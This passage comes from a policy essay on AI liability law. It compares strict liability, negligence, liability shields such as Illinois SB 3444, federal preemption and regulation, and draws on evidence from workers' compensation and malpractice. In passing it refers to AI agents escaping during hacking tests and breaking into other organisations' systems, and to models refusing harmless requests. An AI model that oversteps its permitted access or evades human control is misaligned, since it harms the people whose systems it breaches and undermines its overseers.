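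Cost is another complaint. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, predicts that the AI LEAD Act would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools while the United States competes with other countries. The article also objects to the bill's broad definition of harm, which includes "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Judges would have trouble distinguishing that from ordinary persuasion. The article doesn't estimate the cost of compliance or compare it with the injuries that safer products would prevent.

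The most serious objection is constitutional. AEI argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots say, which would defeat most tort claims over their words, including negligence claims. Judge Conway declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech, and Goldman thinks she was plainly wrong. If he is right, the Future of Life Institute's model bill could be vulnerable, because it treats harmful outputs themselves as the product. The narrower approach in *Garcia* would be safer, although Goldman objects to that too. He wrote that the First Amendment categorically forbids mandatory age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court much weakened that argument about five weeks later, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

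A free-speech defence would help a developer much less if its agent had logged into a hospital's network with a stolen password. The hospital would be suing over what the agent did to its computers, so the developer would have to defend the design on other grounds.

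## The case against relying on lawsuits: liability shields and rules set in advance

Supporters of strict liability, negligence and product liability disagree about what a victim should have to prove, but they all rely heavily on lawsuits to make AI safer. Other people think courts are badly suited to that task. Some want to protect developers from the largest claims, because a ruinous verdict could stop a useful technology. Others want someone to check models before anyone gets hurt, because a verdict comes too late and the fear of one may discourage companies from looking for dangers.

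### Illinois SB 3444

The clearest example of a liability shield is Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The bill would protect a developer from all liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published two documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

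The bill covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to property rights. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either somebody made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, acting without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

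These thresholds resemble those in the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, which makes a developer strictly liable once the harm is large enough. SB 3444 instead removes the developer's liability entirely above its thresholds. If a careless developer's model helped a terrorist poison people, the victims could sue the developer for negligence only if there were fewer than 100 of them.

The developer's lawyers would also have to make some opposite arguments under the ARCH Act and SB 3444. In the hypothetical $1.2 billion payments outage, a developer facing the ARCH Act would argue that missed sales are not property damage, but under SB 3444 it would want them to count, because it would be protected only if the damage reached $1 billion.

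Much of the criticism overlooks a gap in the shield. Suppose a criminal uses a model to help shut down a power grid, and 200 people die. He directed the attack himself and used none of the listed weapons, so the deaths are probably not critical harms under the bill, and the victims' families could still sue the developer.

To qualify for protection, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report on release. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would worry it and how it would respond, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it monitors models it runs itself. It must also state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the risks, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that no outsiders will. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of this, and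 developers could redact trade secrets.

The developer has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". A company could promise to monitor its model, stop a month after release, and still meet this condition, although a court might consider its conduct reckless. The developer needs neither document if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks will differ materially from those of a model it has already evaluated in a similar way.

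A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The bill would treat such a developer as having complied with "subsection (a)", which also excludes reckless conduct. Read literally, the bill might therefore protect a reckless company that had agreed to follow the EU requirements. A court would more likely decide that these alternatives replace only the two documents.

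In practice, most cases would depend on whether the developer was reckless. If it left its test network open because nobody had thought about the danger, the bill would protect it, because that is only carelessness. If its managers had ignored engineers' warnings about the danger, a jury could find it reckless. An expert told Fortune (2026) that proving intent would be very hard. Recklessness is easier to prove, but a victim would still need evidence of what the company knew, and that evidence would be in the company's files. A plaintiff might also quote a developer's public warnings and argue that releasing a model it knew to be so dangerous was reckless in itself.

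OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprinted Wired's observation that OpenAI had until then been mostly on the defensive, opposing bills that might have made AI companies liable. Gabriel Weil called it "pretty indefensible" to give companies near-total protection in exchange for "a very weak requirement".

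Based on the bill's text, I find Weil's criticism persuasive. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois's SB 3444 would accept compliance with another state's substantially similar rules. Illinois might therefore give up its residents' largest claims in return for documents that companies already have to write.

The bill seems to have made little progress. In April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed its last action as being sent to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February. PPC Land reported a committee deadline of 24 April, and experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass. No later report shows it becoming law.

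### Better arguments for a shield

There are better versions of a liability shield than SB 3444. When lawsuits threatened the supply of childhood vaccines in the 1980s, Congress restricted claims against manufacturers but also created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without requiring proof of fault. SB 3444 has no such fund, so it would leave the cost of a disaster with the people who suffered it.

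Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposed a voluntary certification scheme for AI developers that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The scheme would set standards in advance instead of leaving courts to work them out one lawsuit at a time. Because the protection is for misuse by customers, it would not obviously help a company whose own AI agents escaped during a test.

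Ball's proposal depends on the quality of the certifiers. If developers can choose among several, they may prefer the least demanding one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI raised this problem with a different bill, Anthropic's October draft, because he expected auditors to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Government oversight could prevent this under Ball's proposal, but only if officials knew enough to recognise a poor certifier.

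The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts more weight on the cost of regulation to new businesses. Jennifer Huddleston, one of its technology scholars, has long argued that differing state laws are hardest on small companies, and that legislators should check whether existing law already covers a harm before they write new rules. Her argument is a reasonable one against adding strict liability to negligence, but it doesn't support SB 3444, which would remove part of the existing law.

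Competition with China makes the argument more urgent. American developers could face juries in fifty states that their Chinese rivals do not face. If liability slowed the American companies enough for Chinese ones to overtake them, Americans would still be exposed to dangerous AI, but their courts and regulators would have less control over the companies making it. A Chinese developer that only publishes its models' weights may have no American assets for a victim to claim.

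The strength of the China argument depends on how large the damages would be. American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so a few hundred million in damages would hardly slow them down, but a single $50 billion verdict might. The argument therefore supports a cap on the largest awards, perhaps with public compensation above it, better than it supports complete immunity. It also applies to any rule that costs American companies money, including the safety requirements that many supporters of shields would accept in exchange.

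Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who has other reasons for opposing leaving AI mainly to lawsuits, makes a better economic argument for limiting liability. A model that finds security flaws can help thousands of organisations fix them, but its developer collects only part of that benefit. If the developer had to pay for every attack by a criminal using the model, it might withhold the model from defenders too. Ramakrishnan takes this as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. The argument doesn't justify protecting careless developers, because they could take better precautions and still provide the benefits.

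### Preemption and Anthropic's draft

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could protect companies much more thoroughly than Illinois's SB 3444, because tort law is mostly state law and Congress can override all fifty states at once. SB 3444 would change only Illinois law, so a victim in Ohio could usually still sue under Ohio law. The bill would also stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Developers could therefore lose their Illinois liability shield if Congress passed a disclosure law with no liability protection.

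The case for a single national rule is fairly strong on testing and reporting. A developer sells the same model everywhere, and fifty sets of tests could take up time that its safety staff might spend more usefully. Large states can also end up setting rules for people who had no vote there. The case is weaker on damages, because a company can pay compensation in Ohio and comply with every rule in Texas even if the two states have different standards of care.

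Congress has struggled to agree on a trade. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

Four months later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed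 a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker and thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

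As Anthropic described it, its draft bill was not a liability shield. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, wrote that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and favours the states where the text is ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but thought the promised changes, though an improvement, were still unacceptable because the federal standard on offer was too weak to justify overriding the states.

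Cimino defended preemption as a common feature of American law, citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, but these two examples have had very different consequences for victims. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. In 2008 it held that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices barred most lawsuits over devices that had gone through full federal approval. The statute didn't mention lawsuits, but the court counted duties under tort law as requirements.

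The same thing could happen with AI. If a federal law overrode state requirements on outside evaluation, a developer might argue that it also barred a negligence claim for failing to hire an evaluator. A clause preserving common law would counter that argument, but it might not protect a state statute such as the ARCH Act, because a statute isn't common law. If the drafters wanted states to stay free to adopt strict liability, they would need to preserve liability statutes too.

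### Where the companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards asking for more regulation, but neither has clearly endorsed strict liability for frontier models. While OpenAI was backing SB 3444, Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would set up a system for reporting incidents. According to Fortune, developers would also be liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That description doesn't mention fault, so the bill may come close to strict liability for harm to children, but that liability wouldn't extend to harm to adults or attacks on hospitals.

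Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that would require tests and audits and could block unsafe models or withdraw them after release. The draft his company circulated would give officials considerably less power. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to cover the monitoring of models still in development, the stage at which its own agents got out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further and urges governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. These duties don't by themselves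 determine who pays after a failure, but a victim could use a breach as evidence of negligence.

Sam Altman's remarks are harder to classify. A Reuters story published in Japanese by ITmedia, *「AIの多少の悪影響は許容すべき」 OpenAIアルトマン氏、“AIが暴走”してなおAnthropicと主張がズレる訳* (2026), reports his answer when he was asked on Politico's podcast how he differed from Amodei on regulation. He thought the world should accept that a few bad things will happen, so that people can enjoy the technology's benefits and keep the right to decide for themselves.

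A supporter of strict liability could agree with all of that and still want the company to pay when harm occurs. Under SB 3444, victims would often bear the cost themselves.

Altman has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He didn't specify a standard of liability, so the framework could make these companies pay regardless of fault, make them pay only when they are careless, or protect those that take specified precautions. His suggestion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI now favours strict liability, especially since the company supported a liability shield only months earlier.

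### Ramakrishnan's case for regulating first

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits over frontier models. But he argues that no liability rule, including negligence, can be society's main protection.

Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability, disputes Weil's view that courts will rarely question whether a model should have been released at all. He points to a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could likewise find that releasing a model was careless because the remaining danger was too great, even if no further safeguard existed. He found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming its model's dangerous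 behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In the cases he looked at, developers claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

If he is right, negligence covers some of the accidents that Weil uses to justify strict liability. But judges have not yet decided this for AI, and a drug's harm to patients is easier to measure before trial than the chance that a model will do something nobody has seen before.

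Ramakrishnan would also make it easier for victims to sue for negligence. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong for a human, such as stealing money, a jury could infer carelessness from that without expert evidence. He would also expand the duty of care to cover some purely financial and emotional harm. A small clinic hacked by an agent would benefit from both changes, because it would have trouble finding an expert and much of its loss might be financial.

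His case for regulation starts with the concentration of knowledge in a few companies, which control access to the most advanced systems and employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Independent testers depend on those companies' voluntary cooperation, and many are former employees. Society therefore relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own products, but the prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a reason not to look for them.

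Suppose a developer's safety team wants to spend three months testing whether a new agent will break into other companies' systems. If the tests find a problem, the developer can fix it and later cite the tests as proof of care. But a report on the tests would also show that the company knew about the danger, and it could help a victim prove that the agent caused a break-in. If the fix is inadequate, the report might lead to punitive damages. The company's lawyers could therefore reasonably prefer that nobody write the report.

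Companies in other industries face the same temptation, but regulators can demand tests, reports or recalls from carmakers, chemical companies and makers of consumer goods. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face too little of that pressure, and that this is particularly bad because some of the worst risks, such as a model evading human control, are still poorly understood.

The visa applications and the false murder tip don't fully fit the theory, because Anthropic apparently found them by searching old logs, which a purely self-interested company might not have done. Anthropic may have worried more about its reputation or regulators than about damages. Ramakrishnan accepts that developers have motives other than profit, but thinks it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers of dangerous products.

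### Does the objection hit negligence harder than strict liability?

Negligence gives a developer that fears lawsuits more reason to worry about evidence that it was careless, while strict liability gives it more reason to worry about evidence that its model caused the damage.

Suppose everyone agrees that a developer's AI agent caused $50 million in damage, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a jury will find the developer careless. Under negligence, the developer expects to pay $20 million. If the victims obtain an internal report warning of the danger, and that raises the chance to 80 per cent, the developer expects to pay $40 million. Under strict liability, it owes $50 million with or without the report. The developer therefore has much more reason to avoid writing the report under negligence, as long as punitive damages are not at stake.

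Now suppose nobody knows who caused the $50 million in damage. The victims have a 10 per cent chance of tracing it to the developer, but the developer could find out for certain by searching its logs. If it has to disclose what it finds, the search raises its expected payment under strict liability from $5 million to $50 million. Under negligence, with a 40 per cent chance that a jury finds it careless, the search raises the expected payment only from $2 million to $20 million, so the developer has less reason to avoid searching.

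| Expected payment | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause, no warning report | $20 million | $50 million |
| Known cause, warning report in evidence | $40 million | $50 million |
| Unknown cause, logs not searched | $2 million | $5 million |
| Unknown cause, logs searched and disclosed | $20 million | $50 million |

*The figures are invented and leave out punitive damages and legal costs.*

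Ramakrishnan also thinks that negligence makes the problem worse in one respect and strict liability in another. Punitive damages make the difference less clear, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can cost a company a lot of money even if the victim doesn't need that evidence to win. Negligence also penalizes some kinds of ignorance. A jury may decide that a careful developer would have kept better logs, whereas under strict liability poor logs may only make a developer harder to sue.

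My example leaves out that strict liability should encourage more testing before release than negligence does, provided victims can trace the harm. A developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to find dangers it can fix before anyone gets hurt, and it must pay even if it followed industry custom. Developers have the strongest incentive to avoid looking for problems after something may already have gone wrong. We need evidence from other industries to judge how companies actually respond.

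The two rules also differ in what a trial reveals. A family suing for negligence has to investigate what the company did. The parents of Adam Raine allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a model one day before Google's. Under strict liability, they would have less need to look for such evidence, and the public might never hear of it. Ramakrishnan doubts that the loss would be large, because plaintiffs would still want evidence of misconduct to obtain punitive damages. He also thinks it may be wrong to make injured people pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else.

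Legislatures could change some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that failed to investigate or disclose an incident, or that never hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if they had employed no outside investigators. Similar penalties could apply to a company that skipped a safeguard used by a comparable competitor.

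These penalties would leave companies with less to gain from ignorance, but most apply only after somebody has successfully sued. A company could still benefit from keeping no record of an incident that its victims didn't know about. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, and let government officials or independent firms check their work before anyone gets hurt.

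### Regulation and liability together

In a 2024 opinion piece for the Wall Street Journal, Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now has less faith in tort law and writes that such capabilities are emerging. He would still keep liability as a backstop, because a regulator might know too little or become too close to the companies it supervises.

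Dean Ball supports a liability shield, but he disagrees with this position more about lawsuits than about the need for information. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Ramakrishnan wrote that a frontier regulator's most important task, at least for now, was arguably to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

The Effective Altruism Forum post that predicted political trouble for strict liability gives campaigners a more practical reason to focus on regulation. If AI companies are powerful enough to block a strict liability bill, time spent promoting it might do more good elsewhere. But companies can also weaken safety rules, and the reaction to Anthropic's draft suggests that many safety advocates think they already do. The post's argument is a reason to compare the political prospects of particular bills, but it doesn't show that strict liability would be a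 bad law.

Weil responds to those who prefer regulation that it serves a different purpose from liability, because a regulator can only require precautions it knows about. Lori Trahan has taken a similar approach in Congress, backing both regulation through the FRONTIER Act and liability through her draft CLAIM Act.

Regulation could also fix some weaknesses of lawsuits. If developers had to keep logs and report break-ins promptly, a hospital would be more likely to learn whose agent had damaged its systems, and the developer would gain less by not investigating. Liability could in turn give developers a reason to deal with dangers the regulator had missed.

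Lawsuits and regulation can interfere with each other, because any report to a regulator may become evidence in court. A developer might therefore write its reports as vaguely as the rules allow. American aviation has a partial solution. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI incidents could make companies more candid with investigators. A hospital whose systems were breached by an AI agent would still learn that the agent had broken in, but it would have to hire its own expert to explain why.

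## Would strict liability make developers more careful?

Supporters expect strict liability to make developers more careful, while critics expect it to stop useful projects. Economists have a standard model for comparing liability rules, which Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School did much to develop. In the model, both predictions can come true, and sometimes strict liability doesn't change how careful a company is.

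### The best level of care

Shavell (2005) sets out the simplest version in *Liability for Accidents*. Society spends money on precautions and suffers the accidents that still happen. If *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do, the total cost is *x + p(x)h*. The best level of care minimizes this total.

Suppose a frontier developer can choose among four levels of care before releasing a model that could cause a $10 billion catastrophe.

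| Spending on care | Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $500 million | $500 million |
| $100 million | 2% | $200 million | $300 million |
| $300 million | 1% | $100 million | $400 million |
| $800 million | 0.8% | $80 million | $880 million |

*The figures are invented, and assume that the developer could pay the full $10 billion.*

Spending $100 million is best because it prevents $300 million of expected harm, whereas spending another $200 million would prevent only $100 million more. The developer would therefore leave a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe even though it knows how to halve that risk. This may be hard to accept if the harm consists of deaths, but in the model everything has a price and nobody minds risk for its own sake.

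Under strict liability, the developer pays for its precautions and for any harm. Its expected cost is the same as society's, so it spends $100 million. Now suppose the rule is negligence and the court correctly treats $100 million as reasonable care. A developer that spends that much owes nothing, even after a catastrophe. If it spent nothing, it would expect to pay $500 million in damages. Spending more than $100 million would not reduce its liability further, so it spends $100 million under this rule too.

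So strict liability doesn't automatically make a developer more careful. If courts already demand every worthwhile precaution, it only shifts the remaining $200 million of expected harm from the victims to the developer.

### When courts ask for too little

Now suppose the court accepts industry custom as reasonable care, and the custom is to spend nothing. Under negligence, the developer spends nothing and owes nothing, and society bears $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer still spends $100 million, because that spending cuts its expected damages by $300 million. Courts can reject custom, as one did in the 1932 tugboat case, but they may accept it when they have little else to go on.

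A court that required too much care would do less harm. If it required the developer to spend $800 million on care, the developer would do better to spend $100 million and pay for any catastrophe, as it would under strict liability.

Courts also need less information under strict liability. Shavell points out that under negligence, they have to determine both the best level of care and the level the defendant took, whereas under strict liability they need to know only the harm. Negligence can't encourage a precaution that courts can't observe, such as checking the mirror often while driving. Many of the precautions an AI company can take are of this kind. A court can find out whether the company kept logs, but will have trouble telling how attentively anyone read them.

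If victims often can't trace the harm, though, negligence may do better. Suppose they have only a one-in-four chance of discovering whose model caused the catastrophe. Under strict liability, a developer that spends nothing on care expects to pay $125 million in damages. Spending $100 million on care would reduce its expected damages to $50 million but bring its total to $150 million, so it spends nothing. Under negligence, the same $100 million would free it from liability altogether, so it takes care.

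That advantage depends on victims being able to prove carelessness once they have traced the harm. If they could prove it only half the time, the careless developer would expect to pay $62.5 million and would skip the precautions under negligence too.

### Whether to go ahead at all

The two rules also differ when the best decision is to abandon a project. Suppose the model will earn the developer $150 million before safety costs. Under negligence, the developer spends $100 million on care, releases the model and keeps $50 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $200 million in damages. It would lose $150 million, so it cancels the release.

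Cancelling the project is the right decision for society if nobody else benefits from the model, because it earns $150 million but costs $300 million in precautions and expected harm. Under a negligence rule, the developer profits only because other people bear most of the cost.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes the care people take from their level of activity. Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents he still causes, so he has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to go for a drive. Careful taxi drivers likewise charge fares that leave out the cost of injuries to pedestrians, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover those injuries and people take fewer taxis.

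AI developers make similar decisions about quantity. Suppose a developer runs a hacking test in batches of 1,000 agents. The first batch is worth $5 million to it, the second $3 million, the third $1.5 million and the fourth $500,000, because each teaches it less than the one before. Reasonable care costs $400,000 a batch, and each batch still causes $1 million of expected harm. Under negligence the developer pays only for the care, so it runs all four batches. Under strict liability it also pays for the harm, so each batch costs it $1.4 million and it stops after three, which is also best for society.

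Gabriel Weil makes this point less formally when he complains that courts don't ask whether a driver needed such a large SUV. Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks a court might find that releasing a model was careless in itself, which would close part of the gap. But a court would find it much harder to say that three batches of agents were reasonable and the fourth was not.

Shavell (2024) has since argued that courts should stop limiting strict liability to uncommon activities, a requirement he thinks the drafters of the first Restatement invented. If courts agreed, a developer could no longer avoid strict liability by showing that many people use its models. The change would also extend strict liability to many other dangerous activities, perhaps including driving, so judges may be reluctant to adopt it.

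Strict liability can make victims less careful. A hospital that knew a developer would pay for every break-in would have less reason to protect its own network. The usual remedy is to deny or reduce compensation for careless victims. Even then, Shavell shows that no rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both to the right level of activity. Strict liability is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That seems true of escaped agents, because a hospital can improve its passwords but can hardly stop using computers.

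### Benefits the developer doesn't collect

Cancelling the $150 million project may be a mistake if the model also has benefits that the developer can't collect, as in Ramakrishnan's example of a model that finds security flaws. Suppose those benefits are worth $400 million to other organisations. Total benefits would be $550 million and total costs $300 million, so society would gain $250 million from the release. Strict liability would stop the release anyway, because the developer would still expect to lose $150 million. Under negligence, the developer could go ahead if it took the right precautions.

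Despite this danger, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and their colleagues didn't reject strict liability in their 2024 article. They thought the best mix of the two rules needed more study.

The objection is strong for some projects and weak for others. Strict liability isn't wasteful merely because customers value a product at more than they pay, as almost all customers do. When taxi fares rise to cover accidents, the passengers who stop taking taxis are those who valued the trip at less than its full cost. Strict liability is more likely to stop a useful project if the benefits go to people the developer can't charge, or if the company has to release a whole model or nothing.

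A negligence rule also helps such projects by leaving $200 million of expected harm with the victims, who in effect subsidise everyone else's better security. If the benefits justify a subsidy, a government could pay it out of taxes, and the victims could still receive compensation.

Developers also avoid paying for some of the harm they cause, because victims can't trace it or courts don't compensate it. A developer that collects a third of the benefits it creates and pays for a third of the harm it causes might make roughly the right decisions. Nobody has good estimates of either share for frontier AI, so it is hard to say whether full strict liability would stop too many projects or too few.

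Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American innovation tends to flourish where liability is limited. His examples include COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and most software. These examples show that industries protected from liability can do well, but the car and aircraft industries also did well while facing lawsuits.

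### Workplace deaths

The closest historical test of a switch from negligence to strict liability is the introduction of workers' compensation in the United States. Before it, injured workers had to prove that their employer was careless, and could lose if they had been careless themselves or if a colleague had caused the accident. Forty-three states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. In return, workers gave up the right to sue.

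Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that before workers' compensation laws, the family of a worker killed on the job could expect to receive about half a year's earnings. Under the new laws, payments in most states were worth roughly two to eight years' earnings. If liability makes employers more careful, such a large increase should have reduced the number of deaths.

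Workers' compensation did affect safety, but in opposite directions in different industries. The economist Chelius studied death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940 and found that workers' compensation reduced deaths from machinery accidents, after taking account of each state's safety regulations. Buffum later reanalysed the data with more controls. Chelius's method gave the same result, but other versions of the analysis gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

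Fishback found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28 per cent increase in the death rate in coal mining. He compared 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, machinery, working days and strikes. Buffum found a 19 per cent increase in a slightly different sample.

Fishback and Kantor think the difference depends on who could prevent the accidents cheaply. A factory owner could put guards on machines and watch the whole floor. Coal miners worked in scattered rooms and were paid by the ton, so they lost money when they stopped to prop up the roof. Once compensation was guaranteed, they had less reason to stop. Mine owners paid the claims because supervising every room would have cost more. Better reporting of deaths may also explain some of the increase.

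A developer testing its own agents is much like the factory owner, because it can limit what they do and shut them down. It has less control once a customer gives an agent passwords and a job to do. The history of coal mining therefore gives more reason to expect strict liability to work for escapes from tests than for accidents in a customer's business. People harmed by AI are also less likely to take risks because they expect compensation, since few of them earn more by leaving their networks exposed.

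Workers' compensation removed the need to prove fault and raised payments at the same time, so the studies can't show how much of the effect came from removing fault. Buffum also found that railway accidents fell after a 1906 federal law restricted employers' defences but still required workers to show negligence. This suggests that making negligence claims easier to win can improve safety too.

Later studies used differences in how much workers' compensation paid. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. It estimated that the rate of fatal accidents would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. This estimate compares workers' compensation with no compensation scheme at all, so it does not measure how much strict liability adds to negligence.

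Kniesner and Leeth (1991), in *Improving Workplace Safety*, cite a study in which a 10 per cent increase in workers' compensation benefits reduced deaths at work by 4 per cent. The reduction was smallest in small firms, whose insurance premiums hardly reflected their own safety records. Reported injuries rose by about 4 per cent, which Kniesner and Leeth attribute mainly to workers filing more claims. An AI liability law could similarly increase reported incidents at first, even if developers were becoming safer.

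Kniesner and Leeth also compared these incentives with federal safety rules. In the 1970s, complying with the rules would have cost an average firm at least $300 per worker, while a firm that ignored them could expect to pay only $17 per worker in fines. By the mid-1980s, studies estimated that inspections had reduced lost workdays by only 2 to 3 per cent. Kniesner and Leeth concluded that the government should stop setting mandatory standards. Their figures equally support raising the fines, because results under a regulator that rarely inspected firms are weak evidence of what regulation can do.

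### Malpractice and patient safety

Malpractice studies test what happens when negligence liability becomes weaker. Many American states have capped the damages that patients can receive for pain and suffering. If the threat of damages makes hospitals careful, patients should suffer more harm after a cap.

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new research). They compared changes in standard measures of harm to hospital patients in these states with changes in other states over the same period. Patient safety generally fell after the caps, according to the abstract, which the consumer group Public Citizen reproduced. A US government summary, AHRQ's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), describes the published result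 as higher rates of preventable harm in hospitals.

Most other studies have not found such an effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and concluded that caps generally didn't make patients' outcomes worse. They list Zabinski and Black's study among the exceptions, and note that it found more non-fatal safety incidents but no detectable increase in deaths after hospitalisation. They also acknowledge that a study may find no effect simply because its estimates are too imprecise. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in lower damages, helped fund the review.

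The most extreme case in the review comes from military bases, where active-duty patients can't sue their doctors for malpractice. Doctors there ordered fewer diagnostic tests for these patients and spent less on their hospital care, and researchers found no clear effect on birth outcomes. Liability may therefore encourage some precautions that don't make anyone safer. An AI company could respond to liability with similar precautions, such as writing longer warnings or having its models refuse harmless requests.

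*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) used hospital and health survey data going back to 1979 to examine damage caps and changes in the standard that courts expected doctors to meet, such as a move from local to national practice. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that, in areas where care had been poor, the study found that a higher standard went with fewer injuries to mothers and fewer preventable complications. In areas where care was already good, it made no detectable difference. This is roughly what the model predicts when courts stop accepting a careless custom, and the courts achieved it without strict liability.

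The review also found that caps increased the number of doctors in some places. One study found the increase in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in those with a low risk. Liability thus seems to affect how much of an activity people do, as Shavell's theory predicts. Whether a reduction is good depends on the activity, and most patients would not want liability to reduce the number of doctors.

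None of this evidence applies directly to AI. Most doctors have insurance that pays their damages, and they have other reasons to be careful, because they see their patients' injuries themselves and can lose their licence. A frontier developer has no licence to lose and never meets most of the people its models might harm, so it might respond more strongly to damages than a doctor does.

Evidence about accidents in general is no clearer. Rubin and Shepherd found that reforms of liability law in American states between 1981 and 2000 were associated with an estimated 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. Their study compares many reforms across states and years, so other changes may explain part of the result. On road accidents, a Jotwell article counted nearly a dozen attempts to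 measure tort law's deterrent effect and called the evidence mixed.

### The vaccine makers

Supporters of liability shields often cite childhood vaccines as a case of lawsuits driving useful products off the market. In the early 1980s, growing numbers of parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage. By late 1984 only Lederle still sold it nationwide, and health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses. In 1986 Lederle charged $11.40 a dose and set aside $8 of that for lawsuits. Congress passed its vaccine compensation law later that year.

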